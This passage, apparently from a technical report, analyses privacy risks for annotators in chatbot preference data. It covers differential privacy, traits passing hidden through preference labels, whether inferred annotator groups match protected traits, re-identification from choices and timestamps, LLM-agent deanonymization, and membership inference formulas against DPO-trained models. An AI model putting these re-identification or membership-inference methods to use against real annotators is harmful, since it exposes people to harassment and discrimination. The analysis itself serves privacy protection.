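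An epsilon of 8 gives a weak privacy guarantee. It allows an observer's odds about an annotator's group to rise from even to nearly 3,000 to 1, and an epsilon of 3 still allows 20 to 1. These are upper limits, and an actual observer would probably learn much less. But the experiment produced a useful chatbot only at a setting where the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing.

Central privacy for single records reduces accuracy much less. Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model, then use that model to choose among answers from an ordinary public chatbot, which requires no further noise. According to their theory, the extra error from privacy shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error as the data grows. A developer with enough data could therefore ignore it, whereas randomised response reduces the effective size of any dataset by the same proportion.

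Cho and Sun trained their reward model on 32,000 HH comparisons and tested it on 8,000. It agreed with annotators on 58.9 per cent of pairs at an epsilon of 0.5 and on 59.7 per cent at an epsilon of 2. Two methods that add noise while training the chatbot scored between 52 and 53 per cent, close to guessing. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed with epsilon, so noise can't have been the main reason it was low. Cho and Sun attribute the low accuracy to their design, which trains only the last layer of the reward model. They give no result for the same design without privacy, which would show directly how much privacy reduced accuracy.

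These experiments used chatbots with one to seven billion parameters and at most 90,000 labels. A company with millions of labels could tolerate more noise. On the evidence so far, protecting single records is practical, but protecting everything a person contributed is not yet practical at a strength that would hide the person's group.

### Whether traits pass through the labels anyway

Even perfect privacy for each annotator would not hide the views that annotators share. If most of them prefer religious replies, that preference will appear in the totals, and a chatbot trained on the totals will learn it. Differential privacy guarantees only that the chatbot would be nearly the same if any one annotator's data were removed.

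A trait may also pass through labels on material that has nothing to do with it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* with two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter language model. One copy, the student, wrote five continuations for each list of numbers it was given. The other, the judge, was told in an instruction that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. The researchers measured how much this instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each continuation. For each list, they labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

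They then trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, using direct preference optimisation and up to 30,000 pairs. The training data contained no mention of animals. They then asked both students to choose a favourite from five animals, wording the question about 50 different ways. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did in 82 per cent of the questions for cats, 96 per cent for lions and 52 per cent for pandas. The average difference in preference was 13.3 for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas, on a scale whose unit the paper doesn't state.

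A second round of training strengthened the effect for students that only imitated the preferred lists, but weakened it for those trained by direct preference optimisation, to 8.2 for cats, 9.6 for lions and 0.2 for pandas.

The experiment shows that labels can carry a trait even if a reader would find nothing suspicious in the answers. It is much weaker evidence about labels made by people. The researchers read the judge's internal probabilities, which are far more precise than a person's choice, and the judge and student were identical networks. When the judge instead had to name the better of two lists, the effect was weak and inconsistent. With the instruction about cats, the student trained on the normal labels never preferred cats more than the student trained on the reversed labels.

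The only test with human annotators, a small student project, found no reliable transfer of opinions. The project trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter model for each of four countries, using about 600 comparisons per country from neutral PRISM conversations. None of the four models matched its own country's answers to opinion surveys reliably better than it matched the other countries' answers. A test this small could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is only weak evidence against transfer.

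If human traits pass through labels in this way, the methods above would do little to stop it. The judge's labels had their effect without any annotator IDs. Randomised response would weaken a shared leaning in the data, but the correction for flipped labels would restore it.

### Whether suppression only hides unequal treatment

Critics of suppression object that it hides unequal treatment without ending it. In the 60/40 example, an ordinary reward model scores the majority's answer higher whether or not anyone knows about the groups. Once the developer has deleted the IDs, nobody can show that the same people are outvoted each time.

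Noise can add to the harm, because randomised response at an epsilon of 1 roughly doubles the error in estimating any group's preferences. A group with 10,000 comparisons can tolerate this, but the labels of a group with 100 would carry only as much information as 21 clean ones.

The user-level method of Zhang and colleagues could even remove a minority altogether. It drops any annotator whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half the annotators in the batch. If 10 per cent of annotators had clearly different preferences from the rest, the method could discard them all as outliers and train only on the majority. With a minority of 30 per cent, the batch would fail an earlier similarity check and training would normally stop. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either case, and with few labels per person the gradients may overlap too much for the method to separate the groups this clearly.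 But their theory assumes that all annotators share one set of preferences, so it doesn't show that a minority would be protected.

Defenders of suppression reply that knowing about unequal treatment doesn't end it either. A company can keep detailed profiles for years and change nothing, while its annotators bear the risk. They can add that an audit doesn't require profiling the whole workforce, because a developer can recruit a separate panel of volunteers, ask them about their traits and test the finished reward model on their choices.

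Differential privacy can protect such a panel with little loss of accuracy. Suppose 300 volunteers are religious, and the auditor publishes the number whose preferences the reward model predicts worse than chance. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most one. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 gives each person an epsilon of 1 for that count and shifts the published share by about half a percentage point. For a group of four people, the same noise would make the figure worthless, so the smallest groups would again go unexamined.

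The reply is convincing for large, familiar groups, but it fails for people who share an outlook without sharing a trait that anyone thought to ask about. Sorting a panel by religion or age might have missed the 27 dissenting annotators whom Prabhakaran and colleagues found by using IDs. A developer can link each annotator's choices for such a check and delete the links afterwards, but outsiders then have to trust that it deleted them, and nobody can repeat the check on those annotators when a new reward model replaces the one they helped to train.

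## Whether the groups match protected traits

How much harm a list of inferred groups can do depends on what each group's members have in common. An employer who obtained the list would learn little from a group of people who just like blunt answers, but a mostly Muslim group would give the employer something close to a list of Muslims, compiled without asking anyone about religion.

### Averages, groups and individuals

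Studies of annotators and their traits answer three different questions:

- Do people with different traits choose differently on average?
- Do the groups that a model infers from choices line up with traits?
- Can someone who knows a person's group predict that person's trait?

Inferred groups may not match a protected trait even when annotators' averages differ by that trait. In the sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied, the gap between White and Black annotators' average agreement with the majority was only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. If agreement follows a bell curve and the two groups are equally large, guessing an annotator's race from whether their agreement is above or below the midpoint between the two averages would be right only 54 per cent of the time. Sorting annotators by how often they agree with the majority would therefore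 produce groups with almost the same racial mix.

Collecting more choices from each annotator gives a better estimate of that person's habits, but it doesn't solve this problem, because people who share a trait still have different habits. An analyst can infer the trait more accurately by combining many habits that each differ slightly between, say, men and women, as a latent vector does.

Groups can also correlate with a trait without revealing whether any one person has it. Suppose two equally large groups of annotators are 15 and 5 per cent Muslim. Muslims are three times as common in the first group as in the second, and Cramér's V is about 0.17. But anyone who assumed that a member of the first group was Muslim would be wrong 85 per cent of the time.

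### A test on people who label sexism

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether inferred groups match traits. It used EXIST 2024, a dataset in which 348 people labelled 3,260 English tweets as sexist or not and 390 people labelled 3,660 Spanish ones. The labels are yes-or-no judgments rather than comparisons between answers, but an analyst can group the annotators in much the same way.

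The researchers described each annotator with three numbers. The YES rate is the share of tweets that the annotator called sexist, which ranged from 10.5 to 93 per cent among the English annotators. The agreement rate is how often the annotator's label matched the majority of the six people who labelled the same tweet. The third number, label entropy, measures how evenly an annotator with YES rate p divided their answers:

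H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 1 for someone who says yes half the time and 0 for someone who always gives the same answer. The k-means algorithm then sorted the English annotators into three groups.

| Group | Annotators | Average YES rate | Average agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

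Chi-squared tests found no significant link between these groups and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. Cramér's V was highest for ethnicity, at 0.13, and was below 0.07 for gender and age. Mohammadi and colleagues write that a group "describes how a person labels, not who they are".

One weakness of the test is that each team of six annotators labelled a different batch of about 56 tweets. Someone may have a high YES rate because their batch contained more sexist tweets. If the batches were random, though, chance alone would give the YES rates a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. The figures for the three groups imply an actual standard deviation of about 16 points, so most of the variation probably comes from the annotators.

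A more serious weakness is that the three numbers contain little information. The entropy follows from the YES rate, so the method describes people only by how often they say yes and how often they agree with others. An annotator who flags only crude insults and one who flags only jokes about women drivers could have the same numbers. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately left out the content of the tweets, because the teams saw different tweets and groups based on content would partly reproduce the teams. Their test therefore concerns how strict people are about sexism, and men and women could be equally strict on average but object to different tweets.

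The number of groups was also partly a choice. For the Spanish annotators, two groups scored best on a standard measure of how compact the clusters are. The researchers used three because two groups put people with very different YES rates together, and three matched the number in the English data. They report the tests against traits only for the English annotators.

### What a test of 348 people can miss

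The test could have found no link because none exists or because it had too few participants. For a test of two genders against three groups, the chance of detecting a link depends on the number of people multiplied by the square of the true V. To reach significance at the usual 0.05 threshold 80 per cent of the time, this product has to be about 9.63. With 348 people, the smallest V the test can reliably detect is

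V = √(9.63 / 348) ≈ 0.17

An association of that size could mean, for example, that the middle group is half women, the strictest group is 64 per cent women and the least strict is 36 per cent. Most people would call that a clear gender difference, but a study of this size would miss it one time in five. If the true V were 0.1, it would miss the association nearly two times in three.

Even if V for gender was 0.07, the top of the reported range, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.16. The groups therefore can't simply divide annotators into men and women, but one group could easily contain noticeably more women than another.

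The ethnicity result is harder to interpret. V can't be negative, and chance raises it when a trait has many categories. With six ethnic categories and 348 people, groups with no link to ethnicity would typically give a V of about 0.12, so the reported 0.13 isn't a sign of a link. It isn't good evidence against one either. About 75 per cent of EXIST's annotators identify as White. If the share is the same among the English annotators, group 3 contains about 12 people of all other ethnicities, too few to show how Black or Asian annotators are distributed.

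### Personal habits and demographics

Researchers can also check the link in the other direction by testing whether traits help predict choices. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the US had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), ID, or both.

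The four traits slightly improved predictions on new texts rated by annotators in the training data, and the annotator ID improved them much more. Adding the traits to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement.

These results look contradictory, because a real link between race and ratings should also help predict new people's ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues explained them by showing that traits helped most for annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data, and gave no consistent gain for those with a common combination. The model was evidently using rare combinations as IDs. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a college degree, the model can identify her by her traits and predict her ratings from her earlier ones, but it learns nothing about Asian women in general.

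The better predictions that Fleisig and colleagues got from demographics may partly have the same explanation, because their survey answers nearly identified individual annotators.

The experiment covers only four traits and leaves out religion, politics and disability. It also measures accuracy on one rating at a time, where a small but real difference between groups would hardly show. The result is good evidence that personal habits matter much more than these four traits, but weaker evidence that the traits don't matter at all.

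*Who and What?* reaches a similar result with a statistical model that gives every annotator and every text its own baseline. Without the annotator baselines, fifty ratings from one strict woman would count as fifty separate pieces of evidence that women are strict. In two of the four datasets of harmful language it analysed, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no trait had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of the smaller dataset had found differences between demographic groups, and *Who and What?* suggests this may be because that analysis lacked such baselines. Its own method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed some weak ones.

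### Evidence that choices and traits are linked

Some of the best evidence for a link between preferences and protected traits comes from two studies of preference data. Li and colleagues found gaps between religious groups in PRISM, and Movva and colleagues found differences by age, gender and other traits in Meta's Community Alignment dataset. These are differences in averages, and neither study sorted annotators by their choices and then compared the resulting groups with traits.

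In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared annotator groups with demographic traits. They gave each of the 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset a vector based on how often that person had used each label, then used k-means to sort the annotators into five clusters. For each cluster, they listed the most prevalent age group, gender, politics and other traits. They listed one cluster as male, suburban, somewhat conservative and in their seventies, and another as non-binary, rural, over 100 years old and without a high school diploma.

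These portraits are much weaker evidence than they look. To adjust for differences in category size, the method labels each cluster with the category that has the largest share of its own members there. If a dataset has only one non-binary annotator, that person's cluster contains 100 per cent of the non-binary annotators, so the method will almost always label it non-binary, even if everyone else in it is a man or a woman. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted one non-binary annotator in what appears to be the same dataset.

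Deng and colleagues report no significance test for the clusters. With 1,481 people and five clusters, a chi-squared test for gender could reliably detect a Cramér's V of about 0.09, so the data could answer the question much better than the sexism study did.

Other researchers have looked for traits behind divided opinions. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, used a measure of polarisation that is near 0 when an item's ratings have one peak and near 1 when they have two equally high peaks. For each trait, they compared how polarised its members were among themselves with how polarised random sets of annotators of the same size were:

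score = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two of the four datasets come from DICES, a public collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. When people rated whether a conversation was biased, several ethnic groups had statistically significant scores, as did men and women in the larger DICES dataset. These scores were small, between −0.13 and 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the other two datasets, which contain toxic or hateful comments, some scores were further from zero: 0.21 for African American annotators in one and −0.24 for women in the other.

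These scores are hard to interpret. By the formula, a positive score means that a group's members disagree with each other more than a random set of people would, but the paper explains it as a sign that the group disagrees with everyone else. African American annotators have a score of −0.04 in one DICES dataset and 0.09 in the other, so the two datasets give opposite results under either interpretation.

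The significance test is also too lenient. It checks whether a group's score differs from the average score of many random sets. With enough random sets, that average becomes so precise that almost any score differs significantly from it, even one well within the random sets' usual range.

Orlikowski and colleagues used one of the DICES datasets as their safety data and found that knowing a new person's traits hardly helped to predict their ratings. The two findings are compatible, because ethnic groups may differ somewhat in how they rate chatbot safety while individuals within each group differ far more.

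The largest association comes from political content. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, asked crowd workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Use of the label "Speculation" varied with the workers' political ideology (V = 0.27). V was 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy.

But 34 people produced the roughly 3,000 sets of labels behind these figures, about 88 each. Only five were conservative and one very conservative, so the results for "very conservative" workers describe one person. The test also assumes that all the sets of labels are independent. If stable differences between workers account for a tenth of the variation in labels, the 3,000 sets carry about as much information on ideology as 300 independent ones. Chance alone would then typically give a V of about 0.11, and 0.27 would still stand out. If these differences account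 for a quarter of the variation, chance would typically give about 0.17, and the result would be borderline.

Centrists used the label most, and the correlation with a liberal-to-conservative scale was only −0.07, so the pattern isn't a simple left-right split either. A few centrists with a broad idea of speculation could have produced much of the association. Like most of the other studies, this one links labels to a trait but doesn't test whether groups inferred from the labels would match that trait.

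### What else group members may have in common

If an inferred group doesn't match a protected trait, its members may share a way of using the labels. In the sentiment data, Deng and colleagues found that people who often chose "somewhat negative" also tended to choose "somewhat positive". The texts were assigned at random, so this suggests that some annotators avoid the ends of the scale whatever they read. Annotators who compare two answers can also have habits, such as favouring the longer answer or the one on the left. A clustering algorithm will easily group people by these habits, because they affect nearly every choice a person makes.

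A group may also consist of workers who weren't paying attention. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, some workers labelled everything true or everything false. An algorithm would separate these workers from the rest, and an analyst might mistake them for people with very broad or very narrow ideas of harm. Group 3 in the sexism study, which agreed with the majority least often, could contain both careless workers and people who see more sexism than others do.

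Other annotators pay attention but have no settled opinion. Training treats each choice as a measurement of a preference the annotator already had. Survey researchers have long known that people will give answers, called non-attitudes, to questions on which they have no real view. Such an answer may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options, and may change the next time someone asks.

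A simple model can estimate how many annotators have no settled view. It assumes that people with a settled view always repeat their answer and people without one choose at random. If 20 per cent of annotators change their answer when they see the same pair again, about 40 per cent had no settled view, because half of the random answers will match by chance. The estimate is rough because real annotators with a weak preference fall between the two groups.

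*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6 per cent of majority labels for harm. Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who assumes the original majority labels reflect what people believe about harm could be wrong in a substantial share of cases.

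Random answers can create a group that doesn't reflect a shared preference. Annotator 213 in the earlier example picked the blunt answer five times in ten, as would a person with mild tastes or a person with no view. A mixture model might place both kinds of people in a "moderate" group.

Random answers can also hide a real link. If they lead a model to assign half of the annotators to groups at random, V falls by half, and a researcher needs four times as many annotators to detect the link.

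A group based on habits or attention can still match a protected trait. People who work in their second language may misread more prompts and contradict themselves more often. Some disabilities could have a similar effect. Removing "inconsistent" annotators could then remove immigrants and disabled people at higher rates than others, even if nobody tried to infer either trait.

### When a match is more likely

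Groups are more likely to match a trait when the texts are about it. Orlikowski and colleagues point to earlier research in which annotators' traits seemed to affect their ratings most in such cases, for example when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic content. Results from one dataset in *Who and What?* suggest that women rate texts containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than other annotators do. In another dataset, the number of hateful words affected older people's ratings more than younger people's.

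An annotator's preference between two ways of fixing a spreadsheet reveals little about their religion. The developer's choice of prompts therefore partly determines whether the inferred groups are sensitive, even if the developer never looks at annotators' traits.

Even when the content concerns a protected trait, the groups may not match that trait. Deng and colleagues examined tweets about Brexit that six people, three of them Muslim immigrants in the UK, had labelled for hate speech. Two of the three Muslim annotators said that a tweet claiming Islam has no place in Europe wasn't hateful, while two of the other three said it was. Six people are too few to generalize from, but the example shows how wrong a guess based on religion can be.

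A combination of traits may matter when neither trait does alone. In a hate speech dataset analysed in *Who and What?*, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A test of age alone could miss both differences because they can cancel each other out. The sexism study tested each trait separately, so it would have missed a pattern like this.

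Inferred groups are also likely to match political views, because people with similar views often react similarly to many topics. Deng and colleagues found that annotators of tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 formed a spectrum instead of separate clusters. They suggest that the spectrum reflects political beliefs, but they couldn't check because the dataset doesn't record the annotators' politics.

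Even a real match in one dataset may not appear in another. *Who and What?* also randomly split 4,309 annotators into two halves that had judged the same texts. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves.

Some matches arise by chance from which texts each annotator was given. In the hate speech data, Hindu annotators seemed to give lower ratings to texts with slang and misspellings. But they had happened to receive more of those texts, and mostly rated them as not hateful. A model trained on the data could learn this chance pattern as if it were a fact about Hindus.

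### A study that would settle the question

A better study would give all annotators the same pairs of answers, so that their choices couldn't differ because they had judged different pairs. Some pairs would concern religion, gender or politics, and others would be neutral. The two answers in each pair should differ in one known respect.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write such pairs, developed for a different purpose. The researchers turned statements from personality questionnaires into everyday dilemmas with two courses of action, one that fits the statement and one that opposes it. They kept the 2,262 dilemmas that three reviewers unanimously approved, and ten annotators then chose an action for each. With pairs like these, an analyst would know what each choice is about instead of guessing from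 the groups afterwards.

Some pairs should appear again a few weeks later, so that the researchers can tell settled preferences from answers made up on the spot. The researchers would then form and check the groups as in an audit, but before seeing anyone's traits. They would test whether the groups match combinations of traits as well as single ones. They would also have to use the groups to predict the traits of new people, to find out what the groups reveal about individuals.

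The study would have to be large. With three groups and a yes-or-no trait, it would need about 960 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a V of 0.1, and about 3,900 to have the same chance of detecting 0.05. Values this small can matter when a trait is rare. If 5 per cent of annotators have a trait and there are two equally large groups, a V of 0.1 means that about 7 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of the other have it.

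Researchers could start with the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators with IDs, enough to detect a V of about 0.05 for a yes-or-no trait that nearly all of them reported. They could cluster these annotators by their choices and test the clusters against age, gender, education and politics. If the clusters matched none of these traits, developers would have better grounds for treating groups inferred from everyday prompts as low-risk. They would still need separate tests for religion and disability, and for prompts about sensitive subjects.

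## Whether an annotator can be identified from their choices

A correct guess that annotator 212 is Muslim becomes far more dangerous once someone knows who annotator 212 is. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that choices on political or ethical prompts could expose people to harassment or discrimination at work. For that to happen, someone has to connect the choices to a person, and how hard that is depends mainly on what other information they have.

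### Who might try

| Who | What they hold | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads a dataset | Choices, annotator IDs and any text, times or survey answers in the files | Another record of the same person, with a name |
| A client or vendor with two datasets | Choices from two projects, under different IDs | Items the same person judged in both, and a name in one |
| A platform insider | Names, payment details and work logs for every account | Usually nothing |
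| Someone who can only query the trained model | The model's answers, and sometimes their probabilities | A guess at the training data, and a way to connect it to a person |

The insider can look up an annotator ID in the platform's account records, and so can a thief who copies those records. Nothing a dataset's makers remove from the public files affects either of them.

Dataset makers can also accidentally let outsiders identify annotators. Lease, Hullman and colleagues showed in *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (2013) that a worker's ID on Amazon's task marketplace was also the ID of that person's ordinary Amazon account. Anyone who put a worker ID from a published dataset into the web address of a customer profile could open the worker's public page, which might show a name, a photo, product reviews or a wish list.

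Replacing worker IDs with new codes prevents outsiders from tracing annotators by their IDs, but only if outsiders can't work out how the dataset's makers produced the codes. If the makers compute each code from the worker ID with a public formula, anyone with a list of worker IDs can run the formula on all of them and match each ID to its code. A random code avoids this problem if the makers delete or lock away the table that links it to the worker.

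### How many choices it takes

Without such a table, someone has to match records by their contents. Suppose a vendor has named records from one project and wants to find one person among the unnamed records from another. Each bit of information can halve the list of candidates, so singling out one person among N takes at least log₂ N bits. That is about 10.6 bits for a dataset of 1,500 people and 19.8 bits for a platform with 900,000.

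If people always gave the same answer to the same question, and each question split the population evenly, every shared question would supply one bit. Real annotators are less consistent. If two readings of the same question by the same person agree 80 per cent of the time, a shared question supplies

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

The number of shared questions needed therefore rises quickly as people become less consistent:

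| Agreement between two readings | Bits per question | Least needed for 1,500 people | Least needed for 900,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | about 11 | about 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 20 | about 37 |
| 80% | 0.28 | about 38 | about 71 |
| 70% | 0.12 | about 89 | about 167 |

With 38 shared questions and 80 per cent agreement, the vendor's best match among 1,500 records would be the right person only about two-thirds of the time. The vendor would need about 65 shared questions to be right 95 per cent of the time.

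These numbers are small compared with the 67 comparisons that a typical Community Alignment annotator made, but the calculation applies only if the same person judged the same items in both datasets. Preference datasets rarely overlap like that because developers usually write new prompts or generate new answers for each project. Overlap is more likely when a vendor sells the same task to two clients or a platform gives every worker the same screening test.

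The calculation also treats each answer as independent, but someone who likes blunt answers will pick them repeatedly, so the tenth blunt pick gives less information about who they are than the first. In an extreme case, annotators might fall into three equally large groups and answer purely according to their group. Any number of picks would then supply at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which only cuts 1,500 candidates to 500. To narrow the list further, the vendor needs quirks that other members of the group don't share, so choices that are very good for sorting people into groups can be poor for identifying individuals within them.

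Questions on which most annotators agree reveal less on average than questions that split them evenly, but they reveal more about the few who disagree. If 90 per cent of annotators pick one answer, and annotators always repeat their choices, a majority answer reveals only 0.15 bits about the person who gave it, while a minority answer reveals 3.3. Three or four such minority answers, if independent, could single out one person in 1,500. People with unusual views are therefore easier to identify than the averages suggest.

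Finally, the vendor has to know that the person is in the unnamed dataset. If they aren't, some other record will still be the closest match.

### What a group label or a vector gives away

Carey, Dick and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Re-identification Risk*, studied what an attacker can do with a summary of someone's data instead of the data itself. They proved that an attacker who sees the summary of a randomly chosen person can name that person with a probability of at most

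(1/n) Σₒ maxᵢ P(i, o)

Here n is the number of people, o runs over the summaries the attacker might see, and P(i, o) is the probability that person i has summary o. Each term in the sum is at most 1. If the summary is one of three group labels, the sum is at most 3. An attacker who knows everybody's group can therefore correctly identify an annotator from a pool of 1,500 at most 0.2 per cent of the time.

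That figure is an average over all annotators. If a group has only one member, its label identifies that person, much like a small cell in a published audit. A group label also helps an attacker who has other clues by narrowing the list of candidates.

A latent vector is closer to an annotator ID because its numbers are so precise that hardly any two people have the same one. The formula therefore no longer rules much out. If a developer publishes vectors instead of choices to protect annotators, someone who has the encoder and knows which choices went into a person's vector can recompute it and find it among the published ones.

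### Precedents from film ratings

The best-known attack on preference data used film ratings. Netflix had published ratings by about half a million subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Narayanan and Shmatikov linked some of these records to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of each person's ratings. In their 2008 paper, Narayanan and Shmatikov calculated that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99 per cent of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

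Eight film ratings reveal much more about who someone is than eight preference choices do, mainly because subscribers decide which films to watch, while annotators mostly judge what the platform sends them. If one subscriber in a thousand has rated an obscure documentary, knowing that a person rated it gives about 10 bits of identifying information, even without the score. Many people also rate films publicly, some under their own names, but hardly anyone publishes a list of the chatbot answers they preferred at work.

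Knowing which items a person labelled can still narrow the search. Only six people labelled each batch of English tweets in the sexism dataset, so anyone who knew one tweet that an annotator had labelled, perhaps from a screenshot the annotator posted, could narrow the candidates from 348 to six.

Hiding what the items are may do little to prevent an annotator from being identified. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) examines film data in which a company has replaced the films' descriptions with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text. The simulated attacker knows a few of a person's ratings and has the public embedding model. The attacker embeds other descriptions of those films, which a language model can write. For each known rating, the attacker searches each candidate's record for the most similar film with the same score, and adds up the similarities. The candidate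 with the highest total is the best match.

Beková and Alves found that a few ratings were often enough to identify the right person. Rewriting the descriptions to remove titles and names made recommendations worse, and it stopped the attack only if the attacker knew only film titles. A developer who released embeddings instead of prompts and answers would probably have the same problem. But the attacker in this experiment knew ratings that were in the target's record, so the result doesn't show that someone could match a person across two projects whose items are only similar.

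Some ratings data is less revealing. Carey and colleagues estimated the risk of re-identification at around 1 per cent for an attacker who sees four songs drawn at random from each person's listening.

Ratings can also reveal the traits of people who remain anonymous. Beková and Alves cite earlier research that inferred users' gender from their ratings, after training on a small number of users who had disclosed it. The same approach could reveal the gender of annotators who chose "Prefer not to say", because it trains on other people's answers. It would probably work less well on choices between chatbot answers, which have shown much weaker links to gender than to personal habits.

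### Why times, survey answers and writing identify people sooner

A single timestamp can do more to identify an annotator than dozens of their choices. If 1,500 people finish a survey at times spread evenly over 30 days (43,200 minutes), a finishing time known to the minute gives about 15.4 bits of information, as much as 55 shared questions at 80 per cent agreement. The chance that anyone else finished in the same minute is about 3 per cent. PRISM's files record the time to the second, and a participant's browser history or a payment record could link roughly the same time to a name.

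Combinations of places and times identify people even more effectively. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which knowing where someone was at four times was enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

Survey answers can also identify an annotator when combined. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of people in the US. Preference datasets rarely include a birth date, but their other fields can be just as revealing together. In Fleisig and colleagues' data, for example, the survey answers were nearly unique.

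Anonymous writers used to have some protection because searching through their writing took a person hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models have removed that protection, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers' program removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars, so trying all 1,500 participants in a dataset the size of PRISM would cost at most $6,000.

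Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easy targets. These users had never tried to hide their identities, and their years of posts contain far more information than an annotator's prompts. A second test is closer to annotation. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of 125 interviews in which an AI asked scientists how they used AI at work. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It appeared to identify nine correctly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. It misidentified two others, and for the rest it refused or gave no answer.

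Scientists who describe their projects are unusually easy to identify, because their published papers describe the same projects. Most annotators have no such papers, but the doctors and other specialists who write expert prompts often do. Models have also improved considerably since these tests in early 2026.

Taste alone was a much weaker clue to identity than biographical details. Lermen and colleagues set a threshold strict enough for 99 per cent of matches to be correct. They then matched only 2.8 per cent of Reddit users across film communities, but linked 45 per cent of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, where people describe their jobs and education. An annotator who mentions an employer in a prompt is probably at greater risk of being identified than one who judges a thousand pairs.

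Language models can also infer personal characteristics from forum posts. Removing names and places from a prompt makes its author harder to find, but a model may still be able to guess their age or education from the writing.

### What the trained model reveals

Someone with no access to the dataset can try a membership inference attack, which tests whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, developed one for preference data. Their attacker already has a prompt x, the preferred answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂, and wants to know whether a developer trained on this example. The attacker needs the probabilities that the trained chatbot π assigns to each answer, and those from a reference model π_ref, such as the chatbot before preference training. The score is

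π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) − π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)

Training on the example should raise the first ratio and lower the second, so a high score suggests that the example was in the data.

Feng and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm developers commonly use to train a chatbot against a reward model. The table shows the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random unused one. An uninformative score would give 0.5.

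| Chatbot | Data | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stack Exchange answers | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | Film reviews | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | Stack Exchange answers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 | Film reviews | 0.77 | 0.55 |

DPO leaked more because it adjusts the chatbot's probabilities for the exact answers in the dataset. With PPO, only the reward model trains on those answers, so the chatbot's probabilities for them should differ little from those for similar answers. Feng and colleagues also argued theoretically that DPO overfits more, and that a model leaks more when it overfits or has less training data. They attacked only the finished chatbots. A reward model trains on the annotators' choices directly, so publishing one may carry more of the risk they found with DPO.

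The film reviews leaked less because the task was easy. The preferred review was the more positive one, and Mistral-7B could pick it out more than 90 per cent of the time after training on a fifth of the data. It then treated new examples much like those it had trained on.

Even at 0.93, many alarms can be false. If the scores of used and unused examples follow bell curves of equal width, an attacker who accepts one false alarm per hundred unused examples would identify about 40 per cent of the used ones. If only one candidate in a hundred was in the data, about seven in ten alarms would be false.

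A correct membership inference result shows that the training data contained a particular preference, but not whose it was, because the score includes no annotator ID. The result can be linked to a person only if the attacker already knows who judged the pair, or if the prompt itself points to someone, like the invented prompt about Parkinson's disease.

An attacker may instead know who judged a pair and want to find out which answer that person picked. Jiang and colleagues designed their privacy method against this kind of attacker, who has the full text and lacks only the preference. The attacker's success rate is a sign that the model has leaked individual choices only if it is higher than the model's accuracy on pairs it never trained on. If a chatbot favours the answer people preferred in 75 per cent of those pairs, an attacker who guesses 75 per cent of the training picks correctly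 has learned what most people prefer but nothing about this annotator.

### The Mercor breach

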